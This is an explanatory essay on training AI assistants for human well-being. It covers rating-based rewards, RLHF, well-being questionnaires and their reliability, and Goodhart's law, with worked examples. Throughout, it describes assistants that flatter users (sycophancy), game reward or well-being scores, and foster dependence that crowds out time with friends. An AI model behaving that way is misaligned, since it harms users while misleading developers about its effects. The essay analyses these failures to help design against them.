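# Training AI agents to serve human well-being: how well-being is measured, and what goes wrong when an imperfect measure is optimised

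## What it means to train an agent for human well-being

Training an AI agent for human well-being means adjusting a program, by trial and error, so that it improves the lives of the people who use it. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. An agent is a program that chooses actions, and most of those discussed here are assistants built on large language models, which are programs that produce text and can hold a conversation. People ask these assistants about their marriages and worries as well as their work. Developers cannot feed well-being itself into a training run, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A proxy can rise while people's lives stay the same or get worse.

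Suppose a woman has been seeing a man for some months and cannot tell whether he is serious. Every evening she describes the day's messages to an assistant and asks what they mean. The assistant replies that he is probably busy and that she should not read too much into a slow answer. She feels better and gives the reply five stars. After two months the ratings are excellent, but she still does not know whether he is serious, has not asked him, and worries as much as she did at the start.

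The example is adapted from Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that developers should offer a mode built for long-term well-being. They point out that the comforting reply need not be wrong on any given night. The harm comes from weeks of repetition, which a test of single replies would miss.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026), a published case report, describes a similar pattern in a woman in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT at work in the summer of 2024. Over the next two years she began uploading screenshots of her messages and asking whether a new partner was losing interest. During a breakup she asked whether they would get back together. She felt more confident just after using it, but over time she became less confident in her own judgement. She knew that chatbots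 flatter, and told this one not to "sugarcoat" its replies. When it warned her that a reply would be hard to read, she found it more credible, but she still went back for confirmation. Armstrong used no standardised measures and cannot show that the chatbot caused the decline, since the patient had doubted herself long before she used it.

Clinicians have an account of why such relief might not make a person better off over time. An anxious person who sits through the uncertainty learns that the feared outcome does not arrive, and an answer that ends the uncertainty at once takes away the chance to learn this. Friends and relatives eventually tire of the question, but a chatbot keeps answering, and the user can rephrase until the reply addresses the exact fear. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) presents these ideas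 as hypotheses, since no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens that kind of learning. Extending them from patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder to people with ordinary worries is a further guess.

The assistant may still have helped the woman in the example. Without it, she might have spent those two months in a worse state with nobody to ask. To know whether it helped, we have to compare how she fared with how she would have fared without it, or with a different assistant, and five-star ratings contain no information about that.

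### From well-being to a policy

Suppose the developer of this assistant does care about her well-being. The developer's measure of it is the star rating. Software turns ratings into a reward, the number that training makes as large as possible. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose what to do or say. Each of these steps, from well-being to rating to reward to policy, can leave out part of what matters for her well-being.

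A user's rating of an agent leaves out most of her life. If she gives the rating at eleven at night, it records the relief she feels at that moment, but not how she sleeps afterwards or whether she ever has the conversation she was putting off. Questionnaires and diaries would capture more, though each has its own gaps.

Users rate only some replies, so the developer typically trains a second model to predict what a rater would prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. These predictions are based largely on the judgements of people other than the user. Each prediction also scores a single reply, although the problem lies in a series of sixty.

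Training searches for whatever behaviour earns a high reward. A reply can score well because it helped the person or because it soothed them, and if the reward is the same in both cases, training cannot distinguish them. The policy may also change the person who rates the replies, since someone who has come to depend on reassurance may well rate reassuring replies more highly.

### The reinforcement learning loop

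In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. Lambert (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the temperature of the room, and the agent takes an action, such as switching on the heating. The room warms, which changes the state, and the agent receives a reward that is higher the closer the room is to the right temperature. As this loop repeats, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

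For the assistant, the state is the conversation so far and whatever the program can infer about the woman, and the action is a reply. Tonight's reply affects the state in which she opens the app tomorrow, so it matters how far into the future an action's consequences count, which is called the horizon.

Some made-up numbers show how much. Say a comforting reply earns 8 points tonight and changes nothing afterwards. A candid reply, which suggests that she ask the man directly, earns 5 tonight and adds half a point to every later evening. An agent whose horizon is one evening picks comfort, 8 to 5. Candour draws level after six more evenings, and over sixty evenings it leads by 34.5 to 8. Designers often shorten the horizon gradually, multiplying the reward from each further step by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises

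r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. With these numbers and no end date, candour wins only if 0.5γ/(1 − γ) is more than 3, which requires γ above 6/7, or about 0.86. Below that the agent goes on comforting her, and it is doing exactly what its designers specified.

A long horizon also makes it hard to work out which earlier action caused a later result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. If she is calmer after two months, any of the sixty replies may have helped. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback grows sparse and noisy as the horizon lengthens, and that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, which in this case is nightly approval.

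### Training on preference ratings

Developers usually bring human judgement into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model to imitate good replies. They then show raters pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model that scores replies. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

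The common formula for the middle step ties scores to choices. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two replies have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If reply A leads by one point, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore measure which reply raters pick when they see two side by side, not how anyone's life went afterwards.

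As Lambert explains, standard RLHF also drops part of the loop. It scores one complete reply and stops, so there is no later state for that reply to influence. For the woman in the example, this amounts to a time horizon of one evening.

Anderson and colleagues grant that preference ratings work well when a rater can judge success immediately, as with a clear explanation or code that runs. The ratings are also cheap to collect. They become a problem when the reply a person wants to hear differs from the reply that would serve them.

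One known result is sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that pleases the user but that the facts don't justify. Zaboski and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found it in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train these models. Sycophancy is different from kindness. An assistant can tell the woman that waiting for a message is miserable without telling her that the man is surely devoted to her. Raters who reward warmth may reward both statements equally, and training on their choices then doesn't teach the policy to distinguish them.

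### Why developers use simulated people

Fixing this by training on whole two-month stretches instead of single replies is barely practical with real users. Each stretch takes two months, reinforcement learning may need thousands of them, and trial and error would expose anxious people to bad replies.

A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the person an agent talks to during training or testing. It can run through sixty evenings of conversation quickly, then return to the twelfth and try a different reply, so researchers can compare the effects of two replies from the same starting point, which they can't do with a real person. It can also output a number for the simulated person's mood at every step. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full scheme of this kind. Researchers would collect records of emotional events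 from many people, partly by experience sampling, which means asking people several times a day how they feel and what they are doing. They would then infer what causes what in each person's emotional life, and train agents in virtual settings to serve both individual and group well-being over long periods.

Training with simulated people adds another step at which part of human well-being can be lost. A simulated person's well-being is whatever the simulator computes, so an agent can become very good at raising that value without learning to make real people better off.

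### Four accounts of well-being

The example has relied on a loose sense that the woman is "no better off", and philosophers disagree about what that would mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* presents the standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Flourishing belongs to the last group, but this section treats it separately because it leads to a different enough verdict on the example.

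Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, weighed experiences by intensity and duration. A hedonist would add up the relief of sixty evenings and subtract the worry of sixty days. The star ratings can't provide that total because they sample only the pleasant minutes. On this view, if the relief outweighs the worry, the assistant has done her good, even if everything it told her about the man was false. Many people find this hard to accept. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the basis for an objection. This imaginary device would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, without your knowing you were in it. Most of us seem to want to do things, not merely to feel as if we had. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is open to doubt, and the Encyclopedia warns against treating the machine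 as a quick refutation.

On the simplest desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that her current desires come true. Economists adopted such theories largely because choices reveal preferences, while pleasure is hard to observe, and preference training has the same practical appeal. The user wants comfort tonight and gets it, so the assistant succeeds and the star rating is close to the right measure. But she also wants the man to love her, and the assistant's reply does not bring that about. Derek Parfit illustrated a further problem with an imaginary drug that is free, always available and gives no pleasure, but creates a strong craving each morning that the next dose satisfies. If satisfied desires simply add up, taking the drug makes a person better off. An assistant that feeds a nightly need for reassurance and then meets it looks uncomfortably similar. Desire theorists can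 answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to what one would want if fully informed, and the user might well prefer not to be someone who has to ask for reassurance every night.

Objective list theorists think that some things are good for a person beyond pleasure and satisfied desire, usually knowledge and friendship, and sometimes autonomy. The assistant did badly by that standard, because she is as ignorant of her situation as before and has relied on a program to interpret it. Critics call such theories elitist, because they can count something as good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. A hybrid version avoids this by counting the listed goods only when the person enjoys or wants them.

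For Aristotle and his modern successors, living well means exercising human capacities well, reason above all. On this view of well-being as flourishing, the woman lost something by letting the agent interpret another person for her for two months, even if every interpretation was correct.

Anderson and colleagues define well-being, for their purposes, as how far an interaction supports a person's long-term functioning and life outcomes, without choosing among the doctrines. They observe that a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy. Yin and colleagues note that gambling can thrill a player for years while harming their finances, relationships and career. These cases count against momentary pleasure as a measure, but they do not refute a hedonist who counts the pleasures of a whole life. A developer who trains on nightly ratings has in effect adopted the simplest desire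 theory, probably without meaning to.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart put it more cautiously in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity *tends* to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Before an agent is trained on ratings, they may match helpfulness quite well, since raters like relevance and accuracy. Training then favours the replies with the highest ratings, and some of those are rated highly because they flatter the rater.

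Over-optimisation is optimising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Reward hacking is obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not want, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often interpret it as a case of Goodhart's law. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a stricter definition. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates with the true goal while the agent follows some ordinary starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy serves the true goal worse than the starting policy did. Under this definition, the reassuring assistant is reward hacking only if its users fare worse than they did with the version that preceded training on ratings. If they fare the same, the training failed to help them, but it did not produce reward hacking.

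Three questions are easy to run together here, and they need different evidence.

A measure is valid if it tracks well-being among people whose scores nobody is yet trying to raise. One can check this by comparing their scores with how they are really doing. Star ratings for emotional support look doubtful even before anyone optimises them. In a German outpatient clinic, patients with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients did and more often reported helpful use in a crisis, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cautions that self-reported helpfulness is not a clear sign of therapeutic value.

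A measure that is valid before training may not stay valid once an agent optimises it. Suppose the developer replaces the stars with a monthly question about how clear users are on where their relationship stands. Among ordinary couples, the answers might track something real. But an agent trained to raise them could either prompt the woman to have an honest talk with the man or argue her into a false certainty, and her score would rise by the same amount. The developer could tell the two apart only with a study done after training that included a separate check on her life.

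Even a perfect measure of the woman's well-being would leave out the well-being of the man and of the friends she has stopped confiding in. According to Anderson and colleagues, today's objective mostly fails to capture effects on other people. Including those people in the reward requires a welfare function, a rule that combines several people's well-being into one number. Choosing that rule means deciding how much her peace of mind should count relative to his.

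## How well-being is measured

Psychologists measure well-being mostly with questionnaires about subjective well-being, which is how people judge their lives and how they feel from day to day. These measures cover more of a person's life than a star rating, which covers only a few minutes. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* (Pavot, 2018) explains that most researchers now split subjective well-being into a judgement of life as a whole, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. They treat the two kinds of feeling separately because people who report many pleasant feelings do not reliably report few unpleasant ones. The OECD's guidelines for statistics offices (OECD, 2025) also cover whether people feel that the things they do are worthwhile.

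### Five questionnaires

The Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS) has five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life". Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 5 to 35. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* lists a total of 5 to 9 as extreme dissatisfaction and 31 to 35 as extreme satisfaction. If a woman spends two months asking an assistant about one man, her total might not change at all, because her answers also depend on her job, health and friends.

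Researchers usually report two measures of such a scale's consistency. Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, rises when people's answers to the different items go together. The retest correlation compares the same people's scores on two occasions. The developers of the Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS) found an alpha of .87 and a retest correlation of .82 over two months, according to *Optimism and self-efficacy mediate the association between shyness and subjective well-being*. The scale has five items, so an alpha of .87 means that any two items correlate at about .57 on average. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) lists retest correlations for the SWLS in other samples, ranging from .84 after a month to .50 after ten weeks, with .54 after four years. Some of that instability must reflect real change in people's lives.

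The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) measures feelings but not judgements about life. In *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) started from 60 mood words and kept ten for positive affect, such as *enthusiastic*, *proud* and *alert*, and ten for negative affect, such as *upset*, *scared* and *jittery*. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they have felt each one over a period the researcher chooses, so each set of ten gives a score from 10 to 50. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was between .84 and .90 for every period tested. The eight-week retest correlation for negative affect was only .45 when students rated how they felt "right now", but .71 when they rated how they felt in general. The correlation between positive and negative scores ranged from −.12 to −.23, so a developer who tracked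 one would learn little about the other.

Feelings differ in valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how intense) and persistence (how long they last). Pavot notes that PANAS is weighted towards high-arousal feelings. Calm is not among its twenty words, so it registers only as a low negative score. An assistant that soothed the woman could therefore leave her positive score unchanged, while one that got her excited about the man would raise it.

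The World Health Organization's five-item well-being index, the WHO-5, includes an item on calm. In the version that WHO (2024) republished, respondents rate statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor mental well-being and is a reason to check for a condition such as depression. *Sense of coherence, mental well-being and perceived preoperative hospital and surgery related* cites alphas of .84 to .95 for the index's internal consistency and a test-retest coefficient of .81.

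Flourishing can be measured with the PERMA-Profiler, which follows the psychologist Martin Seligman's theory that flourishing consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, cut a bank of more than 700 items down to three for each part, rated from 0 to 10, and added eight more on topics such as loneliness, health and negative emotion. A person's score on each part is the average of its three items. Across almost 32,000 people, many of them volunteers from a website about happiness, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, ranged from .72 for engagement to .90 for meaning. *Psychometric properties of the PERMA Profiler for measuring wellbeing in Australian adults* (Ryan, Curtis and colleagues, 2019) reports an alpha of only .66 for engagement. The five parts also overlap heavily. After allowing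 for measurement error, the correlation between meaning and accomplishment in Butler and Kern's model is .91, so a chart with five bars probably suggests more detail than the data contain.

The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale comes from self-determination theory, according to which people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to others) to do well. It has 24 items. For each need, four items measure satisfaction and four measure frustration, and researchers average the responses. "I feel my choices express who I really am" measures satisfied autonomy, and "I feel the relationships I have are just superficial" measures frustrated relatedness. *Parental Autonomy Support, Parental Psychological Control and Chinese University Students' Behavior Regulation* reports alphas from .77 for frustrated autonomy to .84 for satisfied competence.

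Choosing among these questionnaires partly means choosing among the philosophical accounts of well-being. A hedonist would prefer PANAS, a desire theorist the SWLS, whose items mention ideals and getting what one wants, and an objective list theorist the PERMA-Profiler or the need scale. None of the five checks whether the respondent's beliefs are true, so if the woman wrongly believes that the man loves her, she will score as well as if he did.

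### Measuring feelings through the day

All five questionnaires rely on people summing up a period of time from memory. Pavot cites evidence that such summaries reflect how often people felt an emotion more than how intensely they felt it. Experience sampling avoids most of this reliance on memory because people report their feelings as they have them. Krueger and Schkade call it the gold standard for measuring feelings in daily life, but it is expensive and hard to run with large samples.

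The Day Reconstruction Method is a cheaper substitute. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or dinner, note when each began and ended, and rate their feelings in each one. Krueger and Schkade had 229 employed women in Texas do this for two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. The women described about 14 episodes a day. The researchers then calculated net affect, the average of the positive feelings minus the average of the negative ones, with longer episodes counting for more.

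Some made-up numbers show why the weighting matters. Suppose the woman in the example is awake for sixteen hours. During half an hour with the assistant her net affect is +3, and for the other fifteen and a half hours it is −0.5. Her net affect for the day is

(0.5 × 3 + 15.5 × (−0.5)) / 16 ≈ −0.39.

The star rating comes from the half hour at +3. A diary also records what she was doing when she felt worse, so a researcher could see whether her worry peaks before she opens the app or after she closes it.

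How someone felt on a single day can be a misleading guide to how they usually feel. The OECD removed three questions about feelings "yesterday" from its short core list, partly because such questions need large samples for unusual days to average out. A developer following one user would instead need that person's answers from many days.

### How much of a score is noise

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences and not noise. If each score is a true value plus a random error, then

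reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Nobody observes the true values, but the retest correlation estimates this ratio if people's true values stay the same between the two tests and the errors in the tests are independent.

In the Texas study, the retest correlation was .64 for net affect and .59 for a single question about life satisfaction, compared with .96 for household income. On the simple model, about 41% of the variation in answers to the life satisfaction question was noise. A retest correlation can misstate reliability in either direction, because real changes in people's lives lower it and errors that recur on both occasions raise it.

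Measurement noise also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If two quantities truly correlate at .5, and researchers measure them with reliabilities of .59 and .96, they should expect to observe a correlation of about .38 (.5 × √(.59 × .96)). Krueger and Schkade conclude that the measures are probably good enough for much well-being research, particularly for comparing group averages, where errors tend to cancel.

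Well-being questionnaires are much less useful for judging one person than for judging a group. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* treats a change of 10 points on the WHO-5 as clinically relevant. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of .81, the error in one score has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 12. About four in ten people whose well-being had not changed would then show a change of 10 points or more. An agent that attributed every such change to its own replies would learn mostly from measurement error.

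### Whether the scores track well-being

A measure can be reliable without being valid, for instance if it consistently records how cheerful people like to appear. Researchers test validity by checking whether scores agree with other measures of the same thing, differ between groups that are expected to differ, and predict later events.

*Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (Replication Index, 2019) recounts that the original study of the scale found correlations of .62 to .68 with two single-question measures of life satisfaction. Single questions are noisy, which lowers these correlations. If the scale has a reliability of about .8 and a single question about .6, an observed correlation of .65 would correspond to one above .9 between the underlying quantities. The PERMA-Profiler also agrees well with related measures. Its overall score correlated at .79 with life satisfaction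 and −.74 with depression in Butler and Kern's early samples, and *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context* reports a strong correlation with a separate flourishing scale. All of these measures are self-reports, however, so a habit of answering cheerfully would inflate the agreement between them.

Comparisons between groups are better evidence that a questionnaire measures well-being. Watson and colleagues gave the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) to 61 psychiatric inpatients, whose negative affect scores averaged 26.6, compared with 18.1 in the student-based comparison group. Prediction is stronger evidence still, because a later event does not depend on how someone fills in a form. Low scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) predict suicide attempts, and the OECD describes a consensus, after more than a decade of research, that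 subjective well-being data are meaningful for policy-relevant outcomes. These findings would be hard to explain if the answers were arbitrary, but they do not show that every small rise in a score is a small improvement in someone's life.

### Mood, adaptation and shifting standards

In a 1983 experiment, Schwarz and Clore put people in a good or bad mood, for example by having them recall happy or unhappy events, and found that their mood affected how they judged their lives as a whole. Other studies reported effects from the weather and from finding a dime. Pavot reviews later work and concludes that such effects are generally minimal, if they exist at all. Earlier estimates were higher. Krueger and Schkade cite one study that attributed between 4% and 25% of the variation in various measures to the situation of the moment, and another that put it between 12% and 34%. The order of questions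 can also affect answers, and people may report more happiness in a face-to-face interview than on an anonymous form.

Adaptation can be a problem even when the score is accurate. People get used to changes in their circumstances, so a gain in how they feel can fade. Anderson and colleagues therefore doubt that an assistant that provides momentary boosts will produce lasting improvement. Income is the usual example. Richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people in the same survey, but Krueger and Schkade cite research in which a rise in a person's income had a mostly temporary effect on their satisfaction.

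Such adaptation is difficult to distinguish from a change in how people use the scale. Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10, becomes disabled, drops to 4, and after two years is back at 7. He may feel as good as he did before, or he may feel worse but have lowered his standard for a 7, perhaps because he now compares himself with other patients. Researchers can partly address this by asking everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary person's life each time they are surveyed. If the man now rates that description higher than he used to, his standard has probably fallen. Experience sampling also helps, because rating how tense one feels at the moment requires less comparison with other lives.

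Differences between cultures raise similar doubts. Pavot describes a study of two large international data sets in which life satisfaction was more closely related to people's emotions in individualist nations than in collectivist ones. In the collectivist nations, social norms predicted satisfaction as strongly as emotions did. Translation can also change what a questionnaire item measures. The psychologists who developed the need scale dropped "I feel free to do things my own way" because the Chinese wording seemed to suggest independence from others, which is not what they meant by autonomy.

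### Are the scores more than ranks?

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang published a more basic objection. Answers on these scales are ordered categories. A person who moves from 2 to 3 reports being better off, but the answers don't show that this step is as large as the step from 1 to 2, and an average depends on the size of the steps.

In a hypothetical survey, two groups rate their happiness on a scale from 1 to 3. In group A, 45% answer 1 and 55% answer 3, so the mean is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.1. In group B, everyone answers 2, so the mean is 2.0 and group A looks happier. If the middle answer counts as 2.5 instead of 2, the answers keep their order, but group B's mean rises to 2.5 while group A's stays at 2.1, so group B now looks happier.

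Any value above 2.1 for the middle answer would reverse the ranking, so this comparison is very fragile, but many others are sturdier. If 10% of group A answered 1 and 90% answered 3, its mean would be 2.8, and reversing the ranking would require the step from 1 to 2 to be more than nine times as large as the step from 2 to 3. A defender of the scales can reasonably say that people are unlikely to use them so unevenly. If instead 30% of group A answered 2 and 70% answered 3, no recoding that kept the order of the answers could put group B ahead. Bond and Lang argue that even this ranking is uncertain, because two people who both tick 3 may feel quite different, and the true averages depend on how people are spread within each category, which can't be determined from the answers.

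The OECD also points to evidence that well-being scores correlate with things outside the questionnaire, and to methods researchers have developed to correct for differences in how people use the scale. These make it reasonable to trust large differences in scores, but they give much less reason to trust a small one, such as that between 2.1 and 2.0. Comparing one person's 2 with another's is harder still.

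The dispute matters for training because a reinforcement learning agent adds up rewards. Suppose that under one policy a user answers 1 on 45% of evenings and 3 on the rest, while under another she answers 2 every evening. If the developer codes the answers as 1, 2 and 3, the agent will learn the first policy. If the developer codes the middle answer as 2.5 instead, it will learn the second. The developer has to choose these values before training starts, and often just uses the numbers on the form.

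### Indirect measures

Few people will fill in a questionnaire every evening, so developers use signals that are easier to collect. They can check such a signal by comparing it with self-reports from the same people. Even a signal that tracked life satisfaction perfectly would not match the answers exactly, because the answers contain some random error. If a single question has a reliability of .59, the highest correlation to expect is √.59, or about .77. A correlation of .3 would mean the signal accounts for 9% of the variation in answers.

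Ratings after a chat are self-reports about the reply rather than the person's life. Time spent is even harder to interpret, since someone may come back every evening because the assistant helps or because the worry has returned. Anderson and colleagues observe that revenue and retention targets reward continued use even when a user would be better off using the assistant less. They add that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the original problem. Without that information, developers have little to check ratings or time spent against.

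Sentiment analysis classifies text as positive or negative. Yin and colleagues describe how a classifier trained on one kind of text, such as product reviews, often does worse on another. Messages to an assistant are also an unrepresentative sample of a person's feelings. The woman in the example writes when she is anxious, so her messages would make her life look worse than it is, while her star ratings make it look better.

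Emotions can be inferred from faces and bodies without relying on words. Yin and colleagues point out that people hide their feelings, deliberately or not, to meet social expectations, which makes systems that read a single kind of expression less accurate. Some researchers therefore look for micro-expressions, brief involuntary movements that can reveal a concealed emotion, but most of their data sets contain only a few hundred samples, mainly from laboratories. Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity are harder to control at will, but a racing heart can accompany fear or delight, and models trained on brain recordings from one set of devices and experiments may not work on recordings from another. Detecting sadness also does not identify its cause, which matters because a good response to grief differs from a good response to a failed exam.

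A developer could give a language model two months of a user's conversations and have it predict the user's answers to the SWLS. Its predictions might correlate quite well with people's real answers simply because the conversations mention jobs, illnesses and marriages, which differ between people. But a model that guessed each user's usual life satisfaction exactly and repeated it every month could also achieve a high correlation, and it could never show that an assistant had made anyone better or worse off. To justify using a model's estimates as rewards, as some researchers already do with emotion scores, a developer would need evidence that the estimates follow changes in the same person over time.

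### Why a valid measure can fail as a training target

Validation studies describe people whose scores differ for ordinary reasons, such as illness, work and marriage. An agent trained to raise a score gives people new reasons to answer differently. A score can be treated as the sum of a person's well-being, a reporting effect that covers mood, standards and use of the scale, and random noise. In a normal survey, the reporting effect may vary so little that it hardly matters, and the survey's validity figures do not show how easily an agent could change it. If a compliment just before the question raises the reporting effect by a full point, while weeks of useful advice raise well-being by a tenth of a point, training will favour the compliment.

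When the same agent flatters a million people before they rate their well-being, it pushes all their scores in the same direction, so averaging over more users will not remove the error. Pavot notes that in large surveys one person's bad mood tends to cancel another's good mood, but that works because the moods are unrelated.

An agent could raise people's scores on well-being items without necessarily improving their lives. On one item, people rate how close their life is to their ideal. The rating could rise because their life improves, but also because an assistant talks them into a lower ideal. One WHO-5 statement is about daily life being full of interesting things, and an assistant could become most of those things. The PERMA-Profiler measures engagement partly by how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy, which could rise for someone who cannot put the app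 down. On the need scale, respondents rate whether the people they care about also care about them. An assistant can raise a user's rating by telling her that someone she cares about is devoted to her.

Anderson and colleagues recommend evaluating assistants in studies with the SWLS, the PERMA-Profiler and outcomes specific to each decision. They would use follow-up answers first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers have validated them for training. In the example, one such outcome might be whether the woman has asked the man what he wants.

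## What theory says about optimising an imperfect measure

An assistant can raise a well-being score without improving anyone's life, for example by flattering people just before they answer a questionnaire. Theorists have tried to classify the ways this can happen and to work out how much harm each can do. Their results depend on their assumptions, so most of the disagreement is about whether assistants and their users meet those assumptions.

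### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure.

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, because a top score is usually partly luck. Suppose a developer tests a hundred versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users report the largest gain in life satisfaction. That version is probably good, but a lucky sample of users probably also raised its score.

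Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a score outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Perhaps people who talk to an assistant for twenty minutes a day feel less lonely than people who talk to it for five. At six hours a day the pattern could easily reverse, because talking to the assistant would take up evenings they would otherwise spend with friends. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. Early in training, high reward goes with real quality. Later, the policy produces text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, and superficial features of good answers dominate the score.

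Causal failure happens when an agent acts on something that correlates with well-being but doesn't cause it. People whose lives are going well tend to write cheerful messages, but coaxing a user into cheerful phrasing changes the messages without improving the user's life. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from reward models. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give long answers higher scores, and a policy trained on it then writes longer answers that are no better.

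Adversarial failure requires someone with other goals. A company might pay its product team a bonus for high WHO-5 scores, and the team might send the questionnaire only to users who have just had a pleasant chat. Fronsdal argues in *A Model of Goodhart's Law* that this is not a separate mechanism, since an adversary exploits one of the other three. That seems right, but the category is still useful as a warning. Gao and his co-authors thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

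### Selecting on a noisy score

Regressional failure is the easiest to calculate. Let V be an option's true benefit and let the proxy be U = V + X, where X is noise independent of V. Both V and X are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. If a developer picks the option with the highest U out of 100, its U is therefore about 1.41 × 2.5, or 3.5, on average. Since V and X contribute equally to the variation in U, on average half of that score is true benefit and half is luck, so the chosen option is worth about 1.8. A developer who could see V directly would choose an option worth about 2.5.

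*Photons = Tokens* (2026) sets out the general rule that if ρ is the correlation between proxy and truth, a share ρ² of the gain in the proxy is real and the rest is noise. Here ρ² is one half, so with 10,000 options, the highest-scoring option scores about 5.4 and has a true value of about 2.7. The benefit has grown along with the gap between score and benefit, so noise of this kind makes results disappointing without making anyone worse off.

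Error caused by noise in the scores is fairly easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a developer who knows how noisy each score is can discount the noisier ones more. Suppose the true benefit of replies has mean 0 and variance 1. One reply scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 because more people rated it. The best estimates of their true benefit are 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and 2.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.0, so the developer should choose the second reply despite its lower score.

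All of this depends on the noise being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same sum with errors that follow a power law, under which very large values are far more likely than under a normal distribution. If the error has a thicker tail than the true goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing a still higher score tends to mean choosing a worse option.

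### Objectives that leave something out

A noisy score can still be right on average, but most measures of well-being omit something altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent keeps raising its reward as far as the resources allow.

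Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little without losing reward and use the freed resources to increase something included in the reward. That would raise its reward, so the process would not yet have settled down.

Suppose a user has ten free hours a week. She spends *a* of them getting comfort from an agent and *b* with friends, so a + b = 10, and her well-being is

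W = ln(a) + ln(b).

The logarithms mean that each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The agent's reward is simply *a*.

| Comfort from the agent (a) | Time with friends (b) | Well-being (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

If she starts at one hour, the agent improves her well-being until she reaches five hours, and each further hour lowers it. At nine hours her well-being is back to its starting level, and at 9.9 it is about zero, although the reward has risen at every step. A developer who checked the agent only while she went from one hour to five would have seen reward and well-being rise together.

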